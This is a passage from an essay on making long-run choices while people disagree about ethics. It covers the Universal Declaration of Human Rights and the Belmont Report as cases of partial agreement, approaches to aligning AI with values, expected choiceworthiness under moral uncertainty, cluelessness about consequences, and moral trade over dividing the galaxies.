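Writers often summarise the episode with a remark by the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. As V. Bradley Lewis of the Institute for Human Ecology tells it, someone asked Maritain how people with such different views had agreed on a list of rights, and he replied that they could agree, "provided no one asks us why." In his introduction to the replies that UNESCO published in 1949, Maritain places the remark at a UNESCO meeting. The historian Samuel Moyn writes in *On the champions of human rights* that Maritain wasn't directly involved in making the Declaration, though he had argued publicly for human rights since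 1942. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, also calls his role in the drafting marginal, but explores how he might have influenced it through his contacts with the main drafters.

The real history still supports the case for partial agreement. Huxley's plan was a small version of solving ethics first, and the delegates produced the Declaration without following it or agreeing on a foundation. The vote had a lot to do with confusion over which agency was in charge, so it was not a rejection of philosophy on principle.

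It is less clear what kind of agreement they reached. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, thought that a genuine world consensus on human rights would resemble Rawls's overlapping consensus, with each civilisation justifying the same norms from its own beliefs. The 1948 vote is weak evidence of such a consensus. The Declaration was not legally binding, so voting for it committed a government to little, and much of the world's population lived in colonies with no vote. The countries that abstained included Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion, and South Africa, which was introducing apartheid. Governments that have signed human rights treaties since then have often broken them when they had the power and a reason to, and Rawls would call that kind of support a modus vivendi.

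### The Belmont Report

A US commission from the 1970s shows in more detail how a smaller group can reach such agreement. In 1972 journalists revealed that US government doctors had left about 400 Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, with untreated syphilis for decades to study the disease. Congress responded in 1974 by creating the national commission to recommend rules for research on human beings. Its eleven members included doctors, psychologists, lawyers and ethicists with various religious and secular beliefs.

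The ethicist Albert Jonsen was a member of the commission, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin was a consultant to it. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they reported that the members mostly agreed as long as they discussed particular kinds of cases, such as how much risk a study might impose on a child. When members disagreed, they could usually say exactly what about. But when they explained why they supported a recommendation, Catholics and Protestants gave different reasons, and so did believers and atheists.

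Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the members were more certain of their judgements about cases than of any principle behind them. They compared the method to *casuistry*, an old tradition of moral reasoning that begins with cases where the answer is clear and moves by analogy to harder ones.

Congress had also asked for general principles, which the commission set out in the Belmont Report. Researchers must respect persons, which normally means obtaining their informed consent. They must weigh the risks of a study against its benefits and choose their subjects fairly. These principles are broad enough that a Kantian and a utilitarian can both accept them and most of their applications.

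Jonsen and Toulmin were defending casuistry in their book, so they had a reason to emphasise how well the method had worked. It failed, however, to settle the commission's disagreement over foetal research. In 1975 the law professor David Louisell dissented from recommendations that allowed some research on foetuses that were about to be aborted or could not survive, because he thought the commission was sacrificing innocent human lives to a supposed social need. The members could compare risks to children because they all agreed that children matter, but they had no clear case to start from when they disagreed about whether, or how much, the research subject mattered. Digital beings could present the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

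### Rules for artificial intelligence

People who build AI systems have to decide how these systems should behave while moral philosophers still disagree. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, proposed in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should stop looking for the true moral theory and look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse. He considered three ways to find them:

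- build on an overlapping consensus that already exists, perhaps around human rights;
- ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society or their own moral beliefs;
- combine people's actual views by voting or some similar method.

The three methods may produce different principles, so designers would still need a reason to prefer one method. But they could argue about fairness without first deciding whether hedonism is true.

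Gabriel wanted principles that everyone could accept. In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt*, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) doubt that such principles must exist. They reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would come to share a single ethics. They treat disagreement as normal and ask how to keep it from turning into destructive conflict. They propose letting communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, continuing to revise those norms, and dividing authority among many centres.

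Their quilt works best where communities can follow different rules. Two towns can each set their own rules for an AI tutor, but they need a shared rule for who owns a galaxy. They also need a common limit on what a community may do, for instance if it treats its digital workers in ways that others regard as torture.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, took a related approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic uses words like "good" there in their ordinary sense, whatever that turns out to be, and leaves open whether ethics is objective, depends on culture or is confused in some way. It thinks Claude, like a human being, can try to be good without settling this first. It wants Claude to treat moral questions as open and to spread its confidence over several views.

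Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it thinks about ethics, but Anthropic wants it to act by norms that most people share, such as those against murder, lying and torture. If an argument's conclusion seriously conflicts with these norms, Claude should suspect that the argument is flawed. This is a sensible precaution against clever arguments for atrocities, but someone who followed the same rule in a society that accepted slavery would have distrusted the arguments for abolition.

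According to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026), Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing. That is plausible for a principle like keeping human beings responsible for the use of force. In the same speech, he warned that giving AI systems rights could obscure human responsibility, but people have no common principle for deciding whether AI systems should ever have rights.

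### When useful goods run out

Medicare, medical safety and protection from torture are useful for almost any aim. Hedonists want people to be healthy, and so do desire theorists, who think wellbeing consists in getting what you want, but neither group values health for its own sake. Forethought expects people to stop agreeing on such goods once they have enough of them.

Growing wealth is one reason people with different ethical theories may stop agreeing on what to do. Suppose a society can usefully spend 100 units of resources on health, food and education, and hedonists and desire theorists both want it to do so. Hedonists want to spend the rest on bliss, while desire theorists want to spend it on satisfying desires. If the society has 110 units, they disagree over how to spend 9% of its budget. If it has 10,000, they disagree over 99%, even though neither group has changed its views.

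The other part is how precisely people can change lives. Today's technology allows only fairly crude improvements, most of which help according to both hedonism and desire theory. Forethought suggests that once people can design minds, a life built for maximum pleasure might become an undifferentiated state of bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy. Changes that increased the pleasure in such a life could make it worse according to desire theory.

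A simple model shows why precision matters even if the theories never pull in opposite directions. Suppose that each theory gives every possible way of life a score, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that the two theories' scores have a correlation of 0.8. A society chooses the way of life with the highest score on the first theory. On average, its score on the second theory will fall short of that theory's own favourite by

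(1 − 0.8) × *m*,

where *m* is the average highest score, in standard deviations, among the options available. With ten options *m* is 1.54 and the shortfall is 0.31. With a million options *m* is 4.86 and the shortfall is 0.97. Suppose also that each standard deviation multiplies value by ten, so that a few ways of life are far better than the rest. Then the second theory's supporters typically get about 49% of what they could have had when there are ten options, and about 11% when there are a million. The theories are as closely correlated as before, but a better search has made their disagreement much more expensive.

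Forethought also imagines two groups that each list improvements in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty. The groups can work together for a long time, perhaps for centuries, but eventually they face a choice where one option leads to a near-best future by the first group's view and rules one out by the second group's.

Some of today's agreement may also depend on the need to get along. People who express very unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade with others. A community with its own star system and machines to do all its work would have much less reason to conform.

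People who disagree about happiness machines still have good reason to work together now on curing malaria. The objection concerns what they do after achieving the goals they share. It is serious only if few possible futures would capture most of the available value. On an easygoing view, people might have secured most of that value before their disagreement affected what they did.

### Horrors and fair procedures

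A defender of partial agreement can reply that some agreement doesn't depend on scarcity. Most theories count agony, unlike illness or poverty, as bad in itself and not merely as an obstacle to other things. Even in a society of unlimited wealth, hedonists, desire theorists and people who believe in a list of objective goods could therefore agree to prevent torture.

People who weigh suffering differently would agree less about how much happiness to give up to prevent it. In a future with 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, a safeguard might prevent half the suffering but reduce happiness by 30 units. If a unit of suffering counts four times as much as a unit of happiness, the suffering prevented is equivalent to 20 units of happiness, so the safeguard isn't worthwhile. If it counts ten times as much, the equivalent is 50 units, so the safeguard is worthwhile. Both weights fall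 within MacAskill's rough estimate, so even one careful person could be unsure whether to adopt the safeguard.

People can also agree that suffering is terrible but disagree about who suffers or whose suffering counts. Almost everyone today condemns cruelty to animals, yet most consumers support factory farming. And a society can avoid every horror but still fall far short of the best feasible future, as common-sense utopia does on a linear view. Agreeing on which outcomes are worst is very valuable, but it doesn't settle which future to aim for.

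Agreeing on a procedure seems more promising, because a good procedure could help people choose a target later. MacAskill's viatopia draws on this idea. People who want very different futures could all favour a society with little risk of extinction, where many moral outlooks can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. A hedonist and an environmentalist would each have a chance to persuade the other there.

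Rawls's test is whether they would keep to the procedure once one of them could win without it. Suppose your side has a 30% chance of winning a fair vote on how to use the galaxies. It could also try to seize control, which would succeed 80% of the time and otherwise start a war that destroyed everything of value. Your preferred future is worth 1 to you. If you have an easygoing view and would value your rivals' future at 0.8, the vote is worth

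0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86,

which is better than the 0.8 you would expect from seizing control. If you have a fussy view and would value their future at only 0.01, the vote is worth about 0.31, and seizing control looks far better. A person who respects fair procedures for their own sake would keep to the vote anyway. But a person who cares only about outcomes would not, which is the problem Rawls saw with utilitarianism. Bargaining could give the losing side more than 0.01 and so a better reason to stay.

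People in ordinary democracies also accept defeat partly because they expect to win some later votes and can keep arguing in the meantime. A vote that permanently divided up the galaxies would offer the losers neither of these, so a procedure that people had trusted for centuries might fail at the decision where they most needed it.

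## Choosing while unsure which moral theory is right

Someone may find hedonism and its rivals equally plausible and still have to choose how to act. This moral uncertainty can remain even when a person knows all the relevant facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20. She knows it would buy either a pleasant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may still not know whether she ought to give the money away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

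If there is a good rule for choosing in cases like this, humanity may not need a settled account of value before it acts.

### Weighing theories by credence

MacAskill and colleagues use the word *choiceworthiness* for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option, according to a given theory. A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. To find the *expected choiceworthiness* of an option *A*, we multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory, *v*, by our credence in that theory, *p*, and add up the results:

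*EC(A) = p₁ × v₁(A) + p₂ × v₂(A) + … + pₙ × vₙ(A)*.

The rule they defend is to choose the option for which this sum is highest, whenever we can calculate it.

Suppose a civilisation thinks that hedonism and the theory that wellbeing consists of a list of objective goods are equally likely to be true. It has three plans for its star systems.

| Plan | Score on hedonism | Score on the objective list | Expected choiceworthiness |
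|---|---|---|---|
| A: happiness machines | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: rich human lives | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C: a mixture | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The civilisation should choose C because it avoids the risk of getting nothing. It should do so even though it can be certain that C is not the best plan, since hedonists think A is better and believers in objective goods think B is better.

A simpler rule, known as My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory you find most credible. One problem is that the answer can depend on how we count theories. Under this rule, someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing would kill one person to save ten. If she then noticed that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different theories, with 30% credence in each, the theory that forbids killing would become her favourite and she would refuse. The rule also ignores how much is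 at stake. Someone with 51% credence in a theory on which an act was slightly better than doing nothing would perform it, even if the act was gravely wrong according to the other theory.

Johan Gustafsson once defended the rule of always following the moral theory you find most plausible, but his *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that this can leave you worse off by the standards of every theory you take seriously. Suppose you are about to read an argument that is equally likely to leave you favouring hedonism or objective goods. You will then have a chance to gain 1 unit by the standards of the theory you favour, but you will lose 10 by the standards of the other. If you always follow your favourite, you have an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 10 by each theory's standards, so you can expect to lose 4.5 units on both.

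The main positive argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness is that we already treat other kinds of uncertainty this way. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, but someone who doesn't know it can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is 7. Sometimes we can't even tell which kind of uncertainty we have. A person may doubt that chickens matter morally without knowing whether she is unsure what chickens experience or unsure which experiences matter. It would be odd if she had to find out before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

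Another approach is to imagine a debate among representatives of different moral theories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this *moral parliament* in 2009, when he was developing the idea with Toby Ord, and described it as a metaphor that left many details open. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and the right choice is whatever the delegates would decide. Newberry and Ord favour a voting rule called proportional chances, under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

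In the example above, hedonism would have half the delegates. If each side voted for its own plan, A and B would each have a 50% chance of winning, and each side would expect a score of 5. Both sides would do better by agreeing on C, which gives each of them 6. If C scored only 4 on each theory, both would prefer to vote for their own plans. Critics point out that such results depend on unsettled rules, such as whether delegates may threaten one another or trade votes across decisions.

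### What an answer would be worth

The civilisation can get a score of 6 now by choosing C. If it first found out which theory was right, it could choose A or B accordingly and get 10. Finding out would therefore add 4 to the score, so the civilisation should accept any delay or expense that lowers the score by less than 4.

In general, the value of learning which theory is right is

*p₁ × (best score on theory 1) + p₂ × (best score on theory 2) + … − (highest expected choiceworthiness now)*.

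If C scored 9.5 on both theories, learning which theory is right would add only 0.5. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Rebecca is equally unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She could live only for pleasure or only for study, but she could also have nearly all of both by giving up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. She would therefore gain almost nothing from learning which theory is correct.

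We can express the same loss as a risk of extinction. If extinction counts as zero on both theories and waiting for an answer carries a probability *q* of extinction, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *q*). Waiting is then better than C if *q* is below 40% when C scores 6, or below 5% when C scores 9.5.

Much of the dispute about whether to solve ethics first is about the size of this gap. People who think ethics must come first expect every available compromise to score badly on most theories. Fussy views imply this, since a civilisation that mixed bliss with rich human lives might achieve little by either standard. People who think partial agreement is enough expect to find something like Rebecca's third option, and they could also try to create one. Improving the compromise from 6 to 9.5 would gain 3.5, almost as much as solving ethics.

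The loss of 4 is also a maximum, because it assumes that the civilisation would get the right answer and act on it. If it instead had a method that identified the right theory with probability *r*, following the method would be worth 10*r*. A better compromise therefore requires a more reliable method to beat it: *r* must be above 60% to beat a compromise worth 6, and above 95% to beat one worth 9.5.

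MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a foundation with $10 million to give away. It could fund malaria prevention, which provides a year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. Or it could fund a campaign against keeping hens in cages, which would spare 3,800 hens for every $100, or 380 million in total. The foundation's leader has 99% credence that sparing a hen has no value, and 1% credence that it is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. If the second view is right, the campaign is worth 3.8 million years. Because the leader gives that view only 1% credence, the campaign's expected value is 38,000 years, so the malaria grant is better.

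Suppose she could find out for certain. There is a 99% chance that the answer would not change her decision, and a 1% chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth an expected 37,000 years. At $100 a year, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it.

No study of ethics would make her certain, so suppose that the balance of philosophical opinion is right 90% of the time. The chance that it favours the hens is

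0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108,

mostly because of false alarms. If it did favour them, her credence that hens matter would rise only to 0.009 / 0.108, or 8.3%. But that would be enough to make the campaign worth about 317,000 years, so she would switch.

| How often philosophical opinion is right | What she should pay to learn it |
|---|---|
| always | $3.7 million |
| 90% of the time | about $2.3 million |
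| 75% of the time | about $300,000 |
| 70% of the time | nothing |

Below about 73%, she would give the money to prevent malaria whatever the philosophers thought. The credences are invented, but the example shows that moral research can be worth a large part of a budget even when it is unlikely to change anyone's mind. Foundations and governments spend almost nothing on it. The example also shows that someone who doubts that philosophers are making progress has a good reason not to wait for them.

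### Putting theories on the same scale

The calculation for the three plans assumed that 10 points on hedonism matter as much as 10 points on the objective list, but neither theory implies this. If we multiply all the hedonist scores by ten, the order of the plans under hedonism and the ratios between their scores stay the same. But expected choiceworthiness is now 50 for A, 5 for B and 33 for C, so the civilisation should build happiness machines.

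Sometimes two scales for comparing moral theories seem equally natural. Suppose that on ordinary morality a unit of human welfare counts for 10,000 and a unit of animal welfare counts for 1. Someone who also takes seriously the theory that animals and humans matter equally could raise the animal unit to 10,000 or lower the human unit to 1. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Harry is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal that he would enjoy less. He should avoid the chicken once his credence in equality passes about 0.9% if we raise the value of animals, but only once it passes about 98.9% if we lower the value of humans.

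In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the scale can matter for the long-run future. They imagine someone with equal credence in three views: that value has no limits, that it has both a ceiling and a floor, and that it has a ceiling but no floor. On the third view, the worst futures are far worse than the best ones are good.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
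|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ceiling only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

This person has to choose between two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. For simplicity, let the near-best future be worth as much as the best one and the dystopia be the worst feasible future.

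The table puts the theories on one scale by assuming that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three. On the view with no limits, the safety-focused option is worth

0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.05009.

The safety-focused option is worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.77, on each of the other two views, so its average over the three is 0.53. The upside-focused option is worth 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.6, on the first two views. On the view with only a ceiling, it is worth 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000, or −999.3, so its average is about −333. The safety-focused option is clearly better, and the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction.

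A different method compares the views in pairs. The view with no limits and the view with only a ceiling both count bad things in proportion to their amount, so it is natural to assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. We then have to multiply every score on the view with no limits by 10,000. The best future is plausibly equally good on the two views with a ceiling, so their scores stay the same. The safety-focused option is now worth 500.9 on the view with no limits and averages about 167, while the upside-focused option is worth 6,000 on that view and averages about 1,667. This reverses the verdict, even though the rankings within each theory are unchanged.

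Variance normalisation is meant to give each theory equal influence. It divides a theory's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary across possible futures. Using their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill found that the safety-focused option scored slightly higher, but the result depends on how likely we think each future is.

| Method | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
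|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Variance, all four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Variance, with chances of 30%, 40%, 29% and 1%, from best to worst | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row mean anything. Extinction is worth 0 in all of them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the extinction-to-best method because it makes a theory's weight depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On the view with no limits, this made the best feasible future vastly better. If we keep the value of the best future fixed at 1, the value of saving one life on that view must fall to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that a theory should stop influencing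 our decisions because the universe turned out to be large.

They think the more plausible methods give extra weight to the view that value has no upper limit, at least when every outcome is better than extinction. If so, someone unsure whether value has a ceiling should act much like someone with a fussy view. They also mention the reply that, if we didn't know what kind of universe we lived in, someone who cared mainly about unlimited value would want the most influence in the universes where the most value is possible, and ours may not be one of them.

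Some philosophers think that theories as different as Kant's and utilitarianism can't be compared at all. The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that precise comparisons are often possible between theories that share enough principles. For example, two utilitarians who disagree only about whether fish can suffer could use the value of human happiness as a common unit. This approach helps least in the hardest cases, where the theories have little in common.

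### Theories with very high stakes

On the pairwise scale, the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the view with no limits and 1 on the others. Suppose someone has 99% credence in the view with a ceiling and a floor, and only 1% in the view with no limits. The safety-focused option is worth

0.99 × 0.77 + 0.01 × 500.9 = 5.8,

and the upside-focused one is worth 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 6,000, or about 61. This person should take a 10% risk of dystopia for the sake of a theory that they think is almost certainly false. The same would be true if their credence in it were as low as 1 in 30,000.

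The philosopher Brian Weatherson compares such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence is enough reason to believe. He distrusts anyone who wants us to act as if they were right once we admit they might be. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we usually also have some credence in high-stakes theories that favor the opposite choice, so a theory doesn't prevail just because its stakes are high. This makes the rule less extreme but much harder to apply, since the result then depends on tiny credences that nobody can estimate well.

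A moral parliament gives each theory delegates in proportion to your credence in it, so a theory with 1% of your credence gets 1% of the delegates, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Each delegate needs only their own theory's scores for the options, so the theories don't need a common scale. But a parliament might give too little weight to a real moral disaster that only a few delegates recognise.

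A person can therefore be unsure about both ethics and the rule for handling that uncertainty. They could assign credences to the rules too, but they would then need a further rule to combine them, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues don't think this regress defeats their project, since people still have to act and some choices are plainly more reasonable than others. But it does mean the method can't replace moral judgement. Anyone who uses it to avoid settling ethics still has to take a position on how to compare theories, and the case of the two options shows that this position can determine which option they choose.

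### When nobody can foresee the effects

To estimate an action's expected choiceworthiness, we also need some idea of its consequences. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) distinguishes two ways we might lack one.

If you help an old woman across the road, you delay her and other people by a few seconds. That can change which children people later conceive, and so the course of history. These effects are probably much larger than the help itself, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. But you have no more reason to think that helping her will lead to a future dictator than that walking past will. The two possibilities are equally likely, so they make no difference to the expected value of helping. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and considers it harmless.

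*Complex cluelessness* is more serious. It arises when we have some reasons to expect one option to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving money for bed nets. Saving children from malaria affects the size of the population, but we don't know in which direction, because parents may have fewer children when more survive. A larger population might strain the environment or produce more inventions. These arguments are too different for us to treat better and worse long-run effects as equally likely.

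A person in this position may be unable to settle on a single probability and have to consider a range of them. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers what follows from the *maximality rule*, under which we should prefer one option to another only if it has higher expected value on every probability in the range. He compares bed nets, which save a child's life for about $4,500, with a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children for about $7,500 each.

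Suppose giving to the bed-net charity does 1,000 units more direct good, the future is worth 10¹⁸ units, and, for all we know, the gift could raise or lower humanity's chance of survival by up to one in a trillion. The total difference between the charities could then be anywhere from −999,000 to 1,001,000 units, so the rule gives us no reason to prefer the nets. Mogensen suspects the same problem affects efforts to improve the far future directly, because nobody can observe whether they work. He doesn't insist on the maximality rule and is inclined to believe the nets are the better choice, but he knows of no convincing theory that supports this belief without understating our uncertainty.

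Much of this difficulty concerns facts, so solving ethics would not remove it. A civilisation that learned that hedonism was true would get 10 points only if it could bring about plan A. If its best attempt had a 60% chance of success and otherwise achieved nothing, the attempt would be worth 6 points, no more than the compromise. Cluelessness about facts can therefore make moral answers less valuable.

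One objection to the maximality rule is that it gives arbitrary boundaries too much weight. If the difference between two options ranges from −1 to 2,000,000, we have no preference, but if the lower end moves to 1, we have a definite one. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* suggests using the middle of the range instead, which moves only slightly when the ends do. For the two charities, the middle is 1,000, in favour of the nets. But if the greatest possible harm to humanity's chance of survival were just 1% larger, the middle would be −4,000, in favour of the other charity. Since such a small change can reverse its recommendation, this rule is hardly a reliable guide either.

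Greaves herself doubts the problem is as deep as it looks. Decisions about which job to take or whether to have children have the same structure, and most people make them without feeling paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks people in this debate overstate how much we need to predict outcomes. In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* (2022), he points out that a chess player can't foresee how a game will unfold but still knows not to give pieces away for nothing. Engineers, athletes and politicians also have strategies that work in many situations they could not have predicted. Vinding accepts that we should be less sure of our strategies when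 we care about all sentient beings and very long periods, but he thinks we should still be less uncertain about strategies than about outcomes. His own examples of strategies are building the movement to reduce suffering, persuading society to take suffering more seriously, and promoting cooperation. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* makes a similar point about learning, which seems useful for almost any goal.

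The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because chess players know what counts as winning and have learned which strategies work from millions of finished games. Nobody has seen how even one long-run future turned out. A chess player's resources also help only that player, whereas resources that help people with good aims may also help people without them. Vinding's reply is most convincing for learning and cooperation, which are useful on most moral theories and in most circumstances. But even learning can do harm, since faster research could bring dangerous technologies sooner. Mogensen thinks we can't estimate how innovation affects the risk of extinction.

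## Trade between people with different values

The members of a civilisation hold different moral views and can bargain, each giving up what matters less to them for what matters more. A civilisation therefore doesn't have to choose as one person unsure about ethics would. If its members bargain well, the future might be mostly great according to several moral theories at once, even if nobody has settled which theory is right.

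### A vegetarian and a donor

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, but he thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat because it is convenient. Though neither persuades the other, they agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty for as long as he eats no meat. Victoria would not have given that much for the sake of the poor alone, but the agreement roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. In return for a small sacrifice, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year donated to a cause he cares about.

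Ord defines *moral trade* as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. Each side can refuse a deal if what would happen without it is better, but one person weighing several moral theories has no such default to compare with.

People can trade even when they want opposite things. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the two gifts roughly cancel out, both would prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam. Both can gain from this trade even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each would then value the two gifts together as much as $500 for their own side. They should switch if they each think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

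Moral trade is rare in practice. In 2000 and 2004, websites helped American voters in different states swap votes, so that a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. In 2012 another site planned to match donations meant for the two main parties against each other and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before anyone had traded, probably for legal reasons.

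Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping his promise, and also that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. A contract with penalties can help with the first problem but not the second.

### Dividing the galaxies

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same idea to the long-run future. Suppose most people think common-sense utopia achieves nearly everything worth having, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could build their utopia in the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. There are about 20 billion reachable galaxies, so the utilitarians would lose about one part in 20 billion of what they could have had. The majority would also lose almost nothing, because they care little about what happens so far away. Someone unsure which view is right would consider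 this future near-best on both.

If everyone had an equal share of the galaxies and one person in a million were a utilitarian, utilitarians would start with only about 20,000 galaxies, a millionth of the total. But the other owners might sell cheaply. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a multi-millionaire who has a tiny share of the world's wealth but acquires most of the surviving Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait, because few other people want them as much.

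A bargain like this would also give both sides less reason to fight. Even a group with an 80% chance of seizing everything would do better to accept the deal, because the deal is worth almost as much to it as having everything. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a similar compromise by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds get the vast majority of resources and humans keep some.

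The example depends on the majority not caring much about distant places. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives another version, in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. This would satisfy people who love the Earth's ecosystems, but not people who want nature left untouched everywhere. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described a view on which a great future requires only that your own part of the universe is as you want it and the rest contains nothing morally repugnant. People who find happiness machines repugnant could not ignore 20 billion galaxies full of them.

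### What trade requires

Traders need to want different things, or want the same things to different degrees. One group might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some people might want resources soon, to benefit those already alive, while others might not mind waiting. People who dislike risk could give up claims to remote galaxies, which aliens might already have settled, in return for safer claims nearby.

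Two groups that want the same resources can sometimes share a *hybrid good*, which satisfies both. Suppose hedonists care only about bliss, and a rival group cares mainly about wisdom. If they split the galaxies evenly, each group gets half of the value it could have had. If they instead fill all the galaxies with beings that are both very blissful and very wise, and each group considers such beings 90% as good as its ideal, each gets 90%. The mixture that an uncertain civilisation might choose for itself would also be a hybrid good.

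Trade also can't produce a future that is good on the correct moral view unless somebody holds that view and acts on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider cases in which such people are a minority, but at least about one in a million, or 8,000 people today. Beings that can't bargain for themselves likewise depend on somebody bargaining for them. If most people cared little about digital beings, a minority who did care could pay the majority to treat these beings better, if this cost little.

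Power also has to be spread out. Suppose people with the right view hold 1% of all power and, because of trade, the future's value is the square root of their share, or 0.1. If one person chosen at random ruled everything instead, there would be a 1% chance of a future worth 1 and a 99% chance of one worth nothing, for an average of 0.01. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out that the argument depends on value rising less than proportionally with the share, as it does here, and MacAskill agreed. If value grew in proportion to the share, the average would be 0.01 either way. The reader added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average, which would make concentrated power worse however value depends on the share.

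Finally, people have to keep their agreements. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make contracts unbreakable and bargaining very easy. But even an unbreakable contract doesn't show what someone would have done without it. People who had no use for distant galaxies might pretend to want them so that the utilitarians would pay more. Ord gives a milder example: someone who doesn't care about animals starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

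### When both sides want everything

Hedonists and desire theorists could both hold linear views, on which value grows in proportion to resources. Each group would then want every galaxy used for the kind of life it thinks best. Neither could win the other's agreement by giving up only a few galaxies, and if the best life on one view is nearly worthless on the other, no hybrid of the two would help much.

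People whose views seem similar may have the least to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. They have little to offer each other, because they want the same resources and can't worship both gods at once. Either could reach a good deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

Even a perfect hybrid yields limited gains. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considers two people with linear views who each own a galaxy. If both galaxies become 99.999% as good as possible by both standards, each person gets almost exactly twice what they would have had alone. A hundredfold gain would require a society that was nearly ideal on a hundred different views. So a linear view that started with a thousandth of all resources would, after doubling its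 value, still get only about 0.002 of the maximum possible by its own standard.

How well a linear view does depends mainly on its share before any trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in *N* is altruistic, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people with linear wants, meaning wants that grow in proportion to resources. The rest might simply like owning galaxies. If people with linear wants end up with nearly all the galaxies, this guess implies that altruists would need to be about one in 20 of the population to control half the galaxies. Those altruists would also have to agree with one another about how to use them.

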